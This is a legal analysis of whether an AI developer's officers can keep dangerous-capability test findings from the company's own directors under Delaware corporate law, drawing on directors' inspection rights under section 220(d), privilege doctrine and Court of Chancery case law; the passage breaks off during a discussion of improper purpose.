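# Can an AI company's management withhold dangerous-capability findings from its own board? Directors' information rights under Delaware law

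## The board, its managers and a dangerous finding

The directors of a Delaware corporation are responsible for running it, and each of them has a right to inspect its records under section 220(d) of the state's General Corporation Law. Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test what a model can do before they release it. Sometimes a test shows that the model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Such a result, or an internal report of it, is a dangerous-capability finding. The company's managers may want as few people as possible to read it, and may want to withhold it even from the directors. Whether they can lawfully do so depends on who holds authority inside a corporation.

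### Who runs a Delaware corporation

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, a corporation's business and affairs are to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The directors of a small company may manage it themselves, while those of a large one hire managers and direct them, but the authority is still the board's. The statute allows exceptions, most importantly in practice through the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, which can give some of the board's powers to someone else. Managers who claim a power beyond the board's control should therefore be able to point to the clause that gives it to them.

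Management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, has no comparable grant of power. Under section 142 of the Delaware Code, officers have the titles and duties that the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or a board resolution set for them. The section doesn't mention a chief executive, and the only jobs it assigns to officers are signing documents and keeping the record of stockholders' and directors' meetings. In practice, boards delegate widely, and a chief executive decides most things without asking the board, including who in the company can read which documents. But a chief executive who limits a document to a few readers is using power that came from the board.

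The same person can be both a manager and a director. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, names Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chairperson of the board. Outside directors are neither officers nor employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (a Reuters report from October 2026) names Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as Anthropic's lead independent director. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Outside directors like these have other jobs and do not watch the tests being run, so most of what they know about a model will have come from the staff.

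Under section 141, a board acts by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum, so one director cannot order the chief executive to cancel a launch. Her right to look at records does not depend on a vote, because she holds it personally. Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers. This rule is sensible, because directors cannot check everything. But it also means that the law can protect a board that decides in good faith based on a summary that omits what it most needed to know.

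Stockholders own the corporation's shares. They usually elect the directors and can remove them, and some large transactions, such as mergers, need their vote. But day-to-day authority belongs exclusively to the board, and any oversight rights stockholders have are weak, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. A director need not own shares, but she has duties. The state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes them as duties of loyalty and care, owed to the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of her own, and care means, roughly, informing herself properly before she decides. The law treats document requests from stockholders and directors differently because a stockholder is checking on an investment, while a director is trying to do her job.

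### Why Delaware law applies in San Francisco

Although Anthropic's offices are in San Francisco, California law mostly does not govern disputes between its directors and its officers. American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its officers, its directors and its shareholders.

The leading Delaware case shows how firmly the state's courts hold to it. In *Vantagepoint Venture v. Examen, Inc* (2005), decided by the Delaware Supreme Court, the venture capital firm VantagePoint held about 83 percent of one class of preferred stock in Examen, a Delaware company that wanted to merge. Under Delaware law all the stockholders voted together, and VantagePoint could not block the merger by itself. Under section 2115 of California's Corporations Code, the preferred stockholders would have voted separately,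 and VantagePoint could have blocked it. Section 2115 covers out-of-state companies that do more than half their business in California and have more than half their voting stock held by people with California addresses. Examen sued in Delaware for a ruling that Delaware law controlled and gave VantagePoint no separate vote. VantagePoint then asked a California court to declare that section 2115 covered Examen.

 

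The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply the California statute. It held that only the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs, and it based that holding on the federal Constitution as well as on Delaware's own rule. It reasoned partly on practical grounds that directors and officers need to know in advance which law will apply to them, and that a company might meet section 2115's tests one year and fail them the next. Other rules govern contracts with outsiders and injuries to them, but a dispute over whether a director may read an internal report is clearly an internal affair.

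California law complicates this a little, because section 1602 of the California Corporations Code gives every director an "absolute right" to inspect and copy all of a corporation's records at any reasonable time. The section expressly covers out-of-state corporations with their principal office in California. In *Havlicek v. Coast-to-Coast*, a California appeal court compared that provision with Delaware's, which requires a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. The court asked which state's policy would suffer more if it gave way to the other's, a very different method from the Delaware court's flat rule. A stock market listing does not clearly exempt a company from section 1602. Section 2115 exempts companies listed on the major exchanges, as the law firm Simpson Thacher noted in 2006, and Anthropic joined Nasdaq in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares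 jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But section 1602 has its own test for out-of-state companies, and its text contains no such exemption.

The conflict matters less here because California's statute, as worded, gives directors broader rights than Delaware's. If management cannot withhold a report under Delaware law, invoking California law is unlikely to help it.

### Which developers are Delaware corporations

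Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI has two boards, so anyone asking what "the board" knew has to specify which one. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the parent, OpenAI, Inc., as a Delaware nonprofit dating from 2015. Beneath it is a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, also a Delaware corporation. The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, and it can remove them.

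Alphabet, the parent of Google, and Meta were both Delaware corporations in 2025. Microsoft is a Washington corporation. xAI began as a Nevada corporation and is now part of SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. Delaware's corporate statute and court decisions do not govern the internal affairs of companies incorporated elsewhere, though courts in other US states may find them persuasive. Companies can change where they are incorporated, so the safest check is the cover of a company's latest securities filing, which lists the current state.

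Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are also public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines this as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety and security. Under commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice secured in 2025, they may consider only the company's mission, and no stockholder's financial interest, when they deal with these issues.

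Under section 361, the rest of Delaware corporate law still applies to a public benefit corporation except where the public benefit subchapter adds to it or departs from it, and nothing in that subchapter narrows a director's access to information. The subchapter also gives outsiders little power to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. A suit over that duty generally requires stockholders who hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

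Public benefit corporation status does make the problem more serious in one respect. Under section 365(b), a director's balancing decision satisfies her duties if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board weighing a product's revenue against the safety of the people it might affect can hardly make an informed decision if it has not heard that the product could help someone build a weapon.

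### Why true information can be dangerous

Management may justify withholding a dangerous finding by citing an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term fits when a company hides an accurate test result because it could help an attacker. If the company hides the result because customers might cancel their contracts, its worry is commercial, even if it uses the same term.

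Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to the testing of AI models. A data hazard comes from specific details, and his example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A test report may contain such details if it reproduces the model's answers in full. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a capable person to work out the details. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to try it, and the news that a model succeeded at a dangerous task might do the same. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to the part that matters in information that is already public. A would-be attacker has many options to search through, and a report that ranks a model's most worrying abilities shortens the search.

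All three can worsen what Bostrom called an enemy hazard, in which an adversary obtains information and becomes a greater threat. For an AI company, the adversary might be a thief who breaks into a director's email account, so the hazard can exist even if the director has no bad intentions.

Bostrom catalogued the ways in which information can do harm, but he left open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing. Calling a document an "information hazard" is therefore not enough to justify keeping it from any particular reader. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having.

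The usual practical response is compartmentalization, which means restricting information to named people who need it for a task. An engineer fixing a safeguard sees the results that concern that safeguard, and a colleague on another project does not. This is ordinary good practice for employees. It is harder to apply to directors, because somebody has to decide what a director's task is and what information she needs for it, and section 141(a) makes the board responsible for directing the company.

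### A report and six readers

Suppose a Delaware public benefit corporation with its head office in San Francisco is preparing to release a new model. An evaluation finds that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon. The chief executive limits the full report to six employees and tells the board that the model "passed review with added safeguards". An outside director, who has no dispute with the company and no stake in a competitor, asks for the report. The chief executive refuses, saying the contents are too dangerous to circulate, even to the board.

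The sentence the board heard may be true. The model may have been through a review, staff may have added safeguards, and the reviewers may have been satisfied. But a director who heard only that sentence might reasonably take it for routine good news. She would not know what the evaluation found, how well the safeguards held up, or whether any of the six employees disagreed.

The refusal raises three legal questions, which can have different answers.

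- May she demand the report? This concerns her own right as a director, and what a court will do if the company refuses.
- Must management volunteer it? A right to ask is of limited use to someone who does not know that there is anything to ask for. If she had accepted the summary, she would never have made a request, and the issue would be whether the officers had a duty to tell the board more than they did.
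- Who may restrict it? Even if some limit on access is justified, it does not follow that the chief executive is the person entitled to impose it. The board might set the limit itself, or a court might.

The hazard argument tends to combine two separate questions, whether a director may see the report and how. The danger may justify having her read it in a secure room and take no copy, without giving the chief executive authority to refuse her outright. Secrecy imposed by a government, for instance through classification, is a different matter, but in this example management alone chose to keep the report secret.

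## What a director may see, and how she can enforce it

An outside director who has asked for an evaluation report and been refused is in a strong legal position. Delaware judges have called a director's right to company information "essentially unfettered", and if she sues, most of the burden of proof falls on the company. Her practical difficulties are that the right covers records, which may omit some of what she wants to know about a model, and that a court can take months to enforce it.

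### Why the right is so broad

The right began as common law, which judges develop case by case. In 1961 a Delaware judge wrote, in a case about the books of the Seiberling Rubber Company, that a director's right to examine records "springs from his duty to protect and preserve the corporation". David (2023), then a magistrate of the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears corporate disputes, still relied on that passage in *Mellado v. ACPDO Parent Inc*.

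The director in *Henshaw v. American Cement* (1969) sought access to the company's records under both section 220 and the common law. The court let him examine them because he had shown a purpose connected with his position as a director. The judge added that directors often have a duty to consult the records. A director is responsible for how the company is run, and she can't meet that responsibility properly if the people she supervises choose what she reads.

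A director's right to information comes from her duty and extends only as far as that duty. The judge in *Seiberling* thought that a director who was acting against the company should lose the right immediately. But as long as she is doing her job, management cannot decide how much she needs to know. In *Chammas v. NavLink, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2016) took "virtually unfettered", another common version of the phrase, to imply access at least equal to that of the rest of the board, so management cannot choose what each director receives.

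### Section 220(d), clause by clause

The Delaware Code now gives any director the right to examine the stock ledger, a list of stockholders, the corporation's books and records, "and other corporate records". She must have "a purpose reasonably related to the director's position as a director", which is easy to show if she is doing her job. Deciding whether the company should release a model and checking whether the staff are keeping the board informed both qualify. The statute doesn't require her to suspect anyone of wrongdoing.

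A company's bylaws may also promise directors access, but a director still needs a proper purpose. In the case that David decided, the bylaws opened the books to directors "at all times", and the director argued that his reasons were therefore irrelevant. David rejected the argument because a person who owes the company loyalty can't use his position to obtain its records for an unrelated purpose.

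Under the next clause, a director first has to show that she is a director, that she asked for the records and that the company refused. The company must then prove that her purpose is improper. A stockholder who wants anything beyond the stock ledger or the list of stockholders has to prove that his purpose is proper, make his demand under oath, and describe with reasonable particularity what he wants and why.

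In the biological-weapon evaluation example, the chief executive refused because the contents were too dangerous to circulate. That reason doesn't address why the director wants to read the report, so on the wording of the clause it doesn't meet the company's burden. The possibility that she might leak the report isn't enough either. Noble repeated the older rule that a proper purpose does not become improper because a director might abuse her position and pass information to people who shouldn't have it. The company can sue her if she does.

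The burden can shift to a director who hides her reasons, though. Jose Mellado, the director in David's case, refused to answer questions about his dealings with a Florida health agency that was investigating the company. He also failed to hand over a letter in which he had offered the agency evidence. David therefore made him prove his good faith, which he did.

The final clause lets the court set "any limitations or conditions with reference to the inspection". For stockholders, the Delaware Code allows the corporation itself to impose reasonable confidentiality and use restrictions, and to redact material unrelated to the stockholder's purpose. Subsection (d) has no matching provision for directors. A company can still propose terms, and a sensible director will probably accept reasonable ones, but the court decides if they disagree.

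The statute also treats copying slightly differently for stockholders and directors. A stockholder has a right to inspect and to make copies, while a director has a right to "examine", with copying listed among the things the court may order. One verb is weak support for an argument, but a judge could easily reconcile the text with an order that lets a director read a hazardous report in a secure room but not take a copy.

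The decisions differ somewhat on confidentiality agreements. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation* reports that, in a suit by the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, the court ruled that a director should not have to sign one to get records, since her fiduciary duties already bind her to confidentiality. In Mellado's case, David told the two sides to negotiate a confidentiality order, though Mellado had repeatedly said he was willing to do so.

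### Legal advice and the joint-client rule

A company's lawyers will probably review a test result that could expose it to lawsuits, and their advice about it will usually be privileged. This means the company can keep that confidential advice from other people, including opponents in court. Management might therefore send the finding to counsel and tell the director that she may not see the resulting memo.

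A company ordinarily cannot use privilege to withhold legal advice from a sitting director, because Delaware courts treat her as a joint client of the company's lawyers. In *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* (2023), Vice Chancellor Laster traced the rule to *Kirby v. Kirby*, a 1987 dispute among four siblings who were directors of a nonstock corporation. After one sibling removed the other three, the corporation withheld legal advice it had received while all four were directors. The court ruled that all four had been the client when the lawyers gave the advice, because they had all been responsible for running the corporation.

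*Moore Business Forms v. Cordant Holdings* (1996) applied this to a director whom his colleagues had excluded. Moore had financed a management buyout and held preferred stock in Cordant, with the right to choose one director, Rogers. Cordant offered to buy back Moore's shares, and Moore refused. The other directors then began to discuss the repurchase without Rogers. Once the companies were in litigation, Moore asked for what the other directors had received, and Cordant claimed privilege.

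Vice Chancellor Jacobs ruled for Moore. He reasoned that the client was the whole board, including Rogers, so Cordant could not have expected to keep the advice confidential from him. Moore could see the advice too, because everyone had understood that Rogers was Moore's representative on the board.

Laster noted that Jacobs had recognized two ways Cordant could have limited Rogers's access to information. It could have made an agreement in advance, or its board could have openly appointed a special committee that hired its own lawyers. Cordant did neither and just stopped telling Rogers things, which did not change his rights. A later case added a third method, which applies when a director knows that his or her interests conflict with the company's.

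A court may still have to rule on particular documents. The Delaware Court of Chancery's final order in *John Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc.* recorded that the founder was entitled to privileged communications, with the possible exception of those with a law firm during the short period after someone had contacted it to represent a special committee that did not yet exist.

Delaware companies generally can't withhold even their lawyers' advice from a director. This weakens the argument for withholding evaluation reports from the board, since most are technical documents and many will not be privileged.

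### Which documents count as records

A director's right to records does not cover everything that anyone at the company has written. George Chammas and Laurent Delifer, co-founders of NavLink, an information technology company based in Beirut, sat on its board but no longer ran it. They believed that the other directors were settling matters in secret before meetings. They asked for six categories of material, including everything about NavLink that the other directors had written to one another or to management over many months.

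Noble refused that part. He held that a director who wants communications must have a proper purpose and must ask narrowly enough for the court to know what to order. The messages must also be records of the corporation, which he defined as those that affect its "rights, duties, and obligations". Suspicion that colleagues were colluding did not make their private conversations company records, even if they were stored on the company's servers.

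He was more generous where a request concerned a specific piece of business:

- NavLink had to produce messages to and from the board secretary about draft minutes, including any on outside email accounts, because keeping minutes was the secretary's job. Messages on the same subject that passed only between directors stayed private.
- A large customer, Saudi Telecom, wanted to end two contracts early, and the chief executive had asked the board to choose a response on the strength of an emailed summary. Noble ordered the official documents and any other exchanges that affected NavLink's legal position, but not every conversation with the customer.
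- The two directors could have the "business cases", the internal analyses behind NavLink's expansion plans, because they needed them to vote on the budget and the three-year plan. General communications about sales and marketing were too much.
- They could also see what management had told the company's lawyers about the annual meeting.

NavLink first told the court that the business cases did not exist. The directors then obtained one, for Qatar, and NavLink responded with more than 800 pages of financial information that included others. Its chief financial officer attributed the earlier denial to a typing error. A director who has seen no sign that a document exists is poorly placed to challenge such a denial.

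Mellado asked for even more, demanding thirteen categories of records, most of them informal communications. He and his wife had founded a group of dental practices in Miami and then brought in a private equity firm, which later forced them out of their jobs but not off the board of the holding company. He made the demand after the couple learned, at 9:48 on the night before a meeting to approve a share issue, that two directors had formed a restructuring committee without telling them.

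David recommended that the director get the minutes, the committee materials and the financial records. She also included the agendas, minutes and papers of monthly operations meetings, which two other directors attended. She refused his sweeping requests for email, which looked to her more like a search for evidence to use elsewhere than something he needed as a director. Even the requests he had limited to a topic did not get him a full email search.

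The company had argued that informal messages are corporate records only if they affect its rights and duties. David did not need to decide that question, but she cited a decision about a limited liability company whose manager had information rights parallel to a director's. The court in that case reasoned that if managers conduct business informally, the informal documents are the records. On that reasoning, a company that makes its decisions in a chat program can't say afterwards that it kept no records of them.

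*Schnatter v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (Bouchard, 2019) went further than either of these. According to Fox Rothschild, the court ordered the production of communications about the dispute from directors' personal email accounts and devices, including text messages. Bouchard was head of the Court of Chancery. David's report carries less authority than Bouchard's opinion or Noble's because it was a magistrate's recommendation, open to challenge before a judge.

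### What the 2025 amendments changed

Noble had assumed that "books and records" meant the same documents for directors and stockholders, though directors could get them more easily. This became a problem when Delaware rewrote section 220 through Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which the governor signed on March 25, 2025 (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Overview of the DGCL's Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records*, 2025).

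SB 21 defined "books and records" as a closed list of nine kinds of document. They include the charter and bylaws, board minutes, annual financial statements, and materials that the board or a committee received in connection with its actions. In a stockholder's suit, the court generally can't order the company to produce anything else. The main exception requires the stockholder to show a compelling need and to prove by clear and convincing evidence that specific further records are necessary and essential to his purpose.

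An evaluation report that management has kept from the board is not on the list, because the board never received it. A stockholder of the company in the example could probably inspect the statement that the model "passed review with added safeguards", if it reached the directors in writing and they acted on it. But he would have great difficulty getting the underlying report.

Directors would have been limited in the same way if SB 21 had changed nothing else, because the new definition applies throughout section 220. But subsection (d) now covers "books and records, and other corporate records", and the last four words are new. When Noble and David quoted the subsection in 2016 and 2023, the words about purpose came directly after "books and records". The code's amendment history lists only one change to the section after David's report, the 2025 act.

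SB 21 narrowed what stockholders may inspect but left directors with a right that extends beyond the nine categories. The restrictions on what a court may order also apply, by their terms, only to proceedings stockholders bring.

Management could argue that "other corporate records" means only documents resembling those on the list, such as minutes and formal accounts. The argument isn't hopeless, since the statute doesn't define the phrase. But the list already includes minutes and annual accounts, so the phrase would add very little if it covered only similar documents. Under that reading, officers could also keep a document from a director by never showing it to the board.

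It is less clear how the phrase affects Noble's test for communications. His premise that directors and stockholders draw on the same documents no longer fits the text. His other concern, that a private conversation between two people is not the corporation's record, applies to "corporate records" as much as it did to the old wording. A careful director would still word her request to meet his test.

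### Reports, transcripts, messages and the model itself

None of these cases involved an AI company, so applying them to one takes some judgment.

The evaluation report is the easiest case because staff prepared it for the company about one of its products, and the decision to release the model may depend on it. It closely resembles NavLink's business cases, which the directors could see because they needed them to vote. The label on the file doesn't matter, nor does the fact that only six people have read it.

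The director in the example may also be able to argue for equal treatment if the chief executive sits on the board, as Anthropic's does, because one director has then already read the report. Management will answer that he read it as an officer. David faced this difficulty because the two directors whose papers Mellado wanted were also officers, and she saw no clear distinction between what they received in each role. She ordered production of the papers from the operations meetings because the two had attended those meetings as directors. The argument should help, but the director shouldn't rely on it alone.

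The company could more easily contest a demand for raw transcripts, the full record of what testers asked and what the model answered. The company made and keeps them, and they are the evidence for the report's conclusions, but a director would need to explain why the report isn't enough. She might say that the board heard a reassuring summary and she wants to check it against a sample of the transcripts that the testers rated most dangerous. A demand for every transcript from every test would probably fail, as the broad requests in both cases did. Transcripts are also the material most likely to contain usable instructions for causing harm, so a judge might well attach conditions to her access.

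The subject and sender of staff messages matter a great deal. "All messages about the model" is the kind of request that Noble and David turned down. She would do better to ask for messages in which the person responsible for the release decision approved the safeguards, or in which a tester objected. Those resemble the board secretary's emails because the sender was doing a defined job for the company. If the approval was given only in a chat channel, the case for treating the channel as a record is even stronger.

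A director may want to question the model herself or have an expert do it. But section 220(d) gives her a right to examine records, and a model is software that produces new text when someone runs it. The file holding its parameters is arguably a record, although she would learn nothing from reading its billions of numbers. Logs of past sessions are much more clearly records. She could ask the court to order a demonstration as "other and further relief", but that would be hard to justify, since such relief is meant to support an inspection.

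An outside director may not be able to interpret a biology evaluation alone. The Delaware Code lets a stockholder inspect records through an "attorney or other agent", but subsection (d), which covers directors, doesn't mention agents. This omission doesn't forbid her from using an adviser, but management could object to another person seeing the records, so she would do well to mention the adviser in her demand.

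The corporation must also possess or control the records. The company's copy of an outside laboratory's report meets this requirement, but the laboratory's working notes may not. Corporate groups raise a similar issue, for example if a director of OpenAI's nonprofit parent wants the results of tests that the for-profit company ran. Mellado was a director of a holding company, and David's recommendation covered its subsidiaries' financial records and meeting papers.

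### From demand to court order

A director should first make a written demand that states her purpose and identifies the evaluation, the model and the documents as exactly as she can. If the company refuses, she can sue in the Court of Chancery, which has exclusive jurisdiction over the matter even if everyone involved works in San Francisco. These suits are "summary" proceedings, in which the court tries to decide quickly whether she may inspect the documents and leaves wider grievances for another case.

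Mellado's dispute shows what quickly can mean.

| Step | Date (2023) | Days since the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Mellado sends his demand | July 21 | 0 |
| The company agrees to some records, on conditions, and refuses the rest | July 28 | 7 |
| He sues | August 2 | 12 |
| One-day trial | November 14 | 116 |
| The magistrate reports | November 21 | 123 |

Arguments about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, took up most of the four months. The NavLink directors waited longer. They abstained from the budget vote in June 2015 because they lacked information. The Delaware Court of Chancery issued its discovery ruling in *Chammas v. NavLink, Inc* (2015) in late August, and Noble issued his decision in February 2016, after the board had approved the 2015 budget and the year had ended.

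An AI company could release a model well within either period. A director who wants the report before launch therefore needs a faster remedy, and there is some precedent for one. Mellado and his wife had brought a separate suit in June 2023 to stop the share issue. Sixteen days later a judge granted a short restraining order, saying the request centered on "informational rights", and the company handed over some documents the following week.

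That order depended on the harm they faced as investors, who would have had to either buy shares without proper information or see their stakes shrink. A director with no shares would have to show some other harm that money could not repair, and she may not be able to bring that kind of suit. Laster cited a 2008 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director could not sue on the corporation's behalf, although the stockholder he represented could. It is uncertain whether a judge would delay a product launch so that one director could read a report.

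A court can resolve a dispute over access faster if the parties are already litigating. *In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020) decided a dispute over directors' access to privileged files three days after the hearing.

Delay also creates a risk that a director will be removed and lose her right under section 220(d), which belongs to sitting directors. In the case Laster decided, Ira Weiss was one of three directors of FairXchange, a futures exchange that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase wanted to buy. He thought the board should look for other bidders, and on December 7, 2021 he sent a formal demand for documents about the deal. The next day, holders of most of the preferred stock removed him. The company told him his request was "no longer relevant". The investment funds he represented won access to the legal advice from his time on the board fifteen months after his demand and more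 than a year after the sale closed.

Management can't remove a director on its own authority, but it may be able to persuade the people who can, as the other two FairXchange directors did. At OpenAI's for-profit company, the nonprofit can remove directors. A director who expects a fight should find out who could remove her, and how quickly, before she sends the letter.

A director who sues for information may also have to pay her own legal costs. In Noble, the court left each side to bear its own, even though the directors had won much of what they wanted.

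### One director or a majority

A lone director has to sue to get the report, but a majority of the board can pass a resolution at a meeting requiring management to give it to every director by a certain date. The board can replace officers who ignore the resolution, under the procedure in the bylaws.

A majority of the board can also get more than records. It can have the testers brief the board in person, watch a demonstration of the model, or hire its own expert to repeat the evaluation. It can also postpone the release until it has the answers. So before going to court, the director in the example should ask her colleagues to support her, particularly if she wants access to the model. She can do this within days and would lose little beyond some goodwill.

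A director keeps her own right to information even if the majority sides with the chief executive. At FairXchange, two of the three directors worked with the company's lawyers to keep Weiss out of the discussions, and Laster held that this did not change what Weiss was entitled to see. An evenly divided board can't order anything, but neither half can shut the other out of the company's legal advice. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings, Inc.* (2022), half of the directors sought documents that the other half had withheld as privileged, and the court found that neither half had a better claim to the privilege.

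## When access can be refused, and by whom

Delaware courts allow a company to refuse to show a director its records or its lawyers' advice on only a few grounds, and most of these are available to the board or a committee of directors rather than to management. The chief executive who withheld the biological-weapon evaluation therefore has to show that a recognized ground applies to the director who asked, and that he himself can rely on it.

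### The Morgans Hotel dispute

The list of grounds for refusing a director access that later judges quote comes from a 2013 ruling about Morgans Hotel Group, a Nasdaq-listed Delaware company. Jason Kalisman joined its board in April 2011. He was also a founding member of OTK Associates, the largest holder of Morgans' common stock, with about 13.9 percent. In December 2011 the board set up a special committee of four directors, including Kalisman, to consider the company's strategic options.

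On March 18, 2013, OTK announced that it would nominate seven candidates, including Kalisman, for the board's eight seats. *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013) recounts that the other directors then worked on a recapitalization, a reshaping of the company's debts and shares, without telling him. When he asked, he was told that nothing was in the works.

On Friday, March 29, the company's lawyers emailed Kalisman notice of a board meeting the next day to approve the deal. They attached eleven documents totaling 385 pages. Morgans would give the Delano Hotel in Miami Beach and a subsidiary to investors controlled by another director, Ronald Burkle. In return it would get back some of its own preferred stock, warrants and $88 million of its notes. Burkle's investors would also buy any shares left over from a $100 million offering to stockholders, and Kalisman predicted in his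 complaint that they would own about 32 percent of the company as a result.

The special committee met at 2 p.m. on Saturday and voted to create a subcommittee of all its members except Kalisman. The full board met at 4:30 p.m. and approved the deal, with only Kalisman withholding his support. On Monday the company announced the deal and postponed by eight weeks the annual meeting at which OTK's candidates were due to stand for election. Kalisman sued the same day.

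He demanded documents from the company and subpoenaed four law firms. The other directors claimed attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, which covers material that lawyers prepare for litigation. They cited federal and Nebraska decisions that let a board majority assert privilege against a fellow director. Laster replied that Delaware law is different, and that a majority cannot take away a director's right to information just by claiming privilege in the company's name.

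Laster ordered the company and the firms to produce the documents, including the lawyers' internal discussions. They could withhold only legal advice and work product from after the March 30 board meeting that concerned the matters in the lawsuit. He accepted that tension had probably begun when OTK announced its candidates, but he would not move the cutoff back to that date because the other directors had misled Kalisman in the meantime. To address the concern that Kalisman would share the documents with OTK, he adopted Kalisman's own proposal for a confidentiality order with a "Kalisman-only" category.

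Laster recognized three limits on a director's access to privileged material: an agreement made in advance, a special committee formed openly, and sufficient adversity between the director and the corporation. He did not say that these limits apply to ordinary business records, which include most evaluation reports.

### An agreement made in advance

A contract made before a dispute can limit a director's access to information. Such a term would most naturally appear when an investor negotiates the right to choose a director, as Moore Business Forms did at Cordant. Nobody claimed that Morgans had such an agreement, so Laster said little more than that courts had not fully determined how far such agreements can restrict access.

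A director has a right to information so that she can do her duty, and the law limits how far she can sign that duty away. She could probably agree to read the most sensitive findings only on company premises. But if she agreed never to see them, she would be partly unable to oversee the company's main risk, and a court might well refuse to enforce the agreement.

The terms that Jose Mellado's company offered him would fail this test because he had not agreed to them in advance. According to David, the company was willing to hand over minutes, committee papers and financial records if he signed a confidentiality agreement and promised not to use them in any litigation without its consent. It made the offer a week after his demand, and he sued instead of accepting. An AI company's internal security policy would also fail if the director never agreed to it. If she has only promised to keep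 board papers confidential, that promise limits whom she may tell but doesn't limit what she may read.

### A special committee formed openly

Section 141(c) of the Delaware Code lets a board give some of its authority to a committee of directors. The board normally does this by a resolution that defines the committee's task. When the board of the broadcaster CBS set up a committee by resolution in 2016 to consider a merger, it gave the committee the "full powers, authorities, duties, rights and responsibilities of the Board" on that subject and told the company's officers and employees to cooperate. The six employees who hold the full evaluation report are not a board committee, regardless of what the chief executive calls them, because a committee consists of directors and gets its authority from the board.

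A committee formed only to divide up the board's work does not automatically bar other directors from information on its subject. The board can use a committee to withhold legal advice from a director only if it forms the committee openly, with that director's knowledge. The committee can then hire its own lawyers and keep its communications with them confidential, at least as far as its continuing work requires. Laster's examples were conducting an internal investigation and negotiating a deal in which someone has a personal interest.

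He did not decide whether the committee must update the other directors, or whether its papers stay confidential once it has finished its work. Both questions would matter to an AI company whose board referred a dangerous-capability finding to a committee of two directors. If the whole board still had to vote on releasing the model, the other directors would need to know something about what the committee had read.

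The restructuring committee at Mellado's company does not meet these conditions, because it had existed for almost seven weeks before he and his wife heard of it. The judge who granted them a short restraining order listed the exclusion of directors from the deliberations among the deal's "many troubling aspects". At Morgans, too, the other directors could rely on their subcommittee only once they had formed it in front of Kalisman. Laster treated the subcommittee as valid in the document dispute, though Kalisman was challenging its validity.

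### Sufficient adversity

A board or committee may withhold the corporation's confidential legal advice on a subject from a director who is adverse to the corporation on that subject. A director is adverse when her interests conflict with the corporation's openly enough that she can no longer reasonably expect to share that advice. Bouchard (2018), in *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*, added that the corporation must prove when the adversity became sufficient to justify withholding it.

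A director's real conflict of interest does not justify refusing him access if the other directors hide the conflict from him. Bouchard quoted a 1997 opinion by Jacobs, the judge in the Cordant case, saying that the board must use "appropriate governance procedures". Rogers's interests did conflict with Cordant's, but he still counted as a client of the board's lawyers because his colleagues hid this from him.

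A director can disagree with management without being adverse to the company. If she opposes a launch or thinks the chief executive is reckless, she still wants what she believes is good for the company. The outside director in the example has no conflicting interest, and asking for the report can't create one. If it did, directors would lose their right to information whenever they used it.

A director who sues for an evaluation report might become adverse to the company, but only on a narrow subject. After the March 30 meetings, Kalisman could no longer expect to see his company's legal advice about the matters in his lawsuit. A director suing for the report should likewise expect the company to withhold its legal advice about opposing her suit. Her suit gives the company no reason to withhold the report itself, which existed before the suit and isn't legal advice.

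### Improper purpose

The ground for refusal that applies most directly to ordinary records comes from the proper-purpose requirement in section 220(d). American courts once disagreed about whether a director's motives mattered. The 1961 decision in *State v. Seiberling Rubber Company* described one group of states in which motive was irrelevant and the company's only remedy against a hostile director was to remove him. In other states, a company could refuse a director who meant to harm or harass it. Delaware chose the second rule, but its courts have made an improper purpose hard to prove.

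The dispute at American Cement shows how hostile a director can be toward a company without losing access to its records. The company had sued one of its directors, William Caldwell, and several others for $1.6 million over an allegedly fraudulent transaction, and Caldwell had countersued for $900,000. William Henshaw, another director, thought the company's case had no merit and wanted to see the records. He was probably also preparing to contest the next board election. The company said his inspection would be "back door discovery" for the people it was suing. The concern had some basis, because the helpers Henshaw had named included Caldwell's assistant, who was also a defendant, and lawyers from the firm defending both men.

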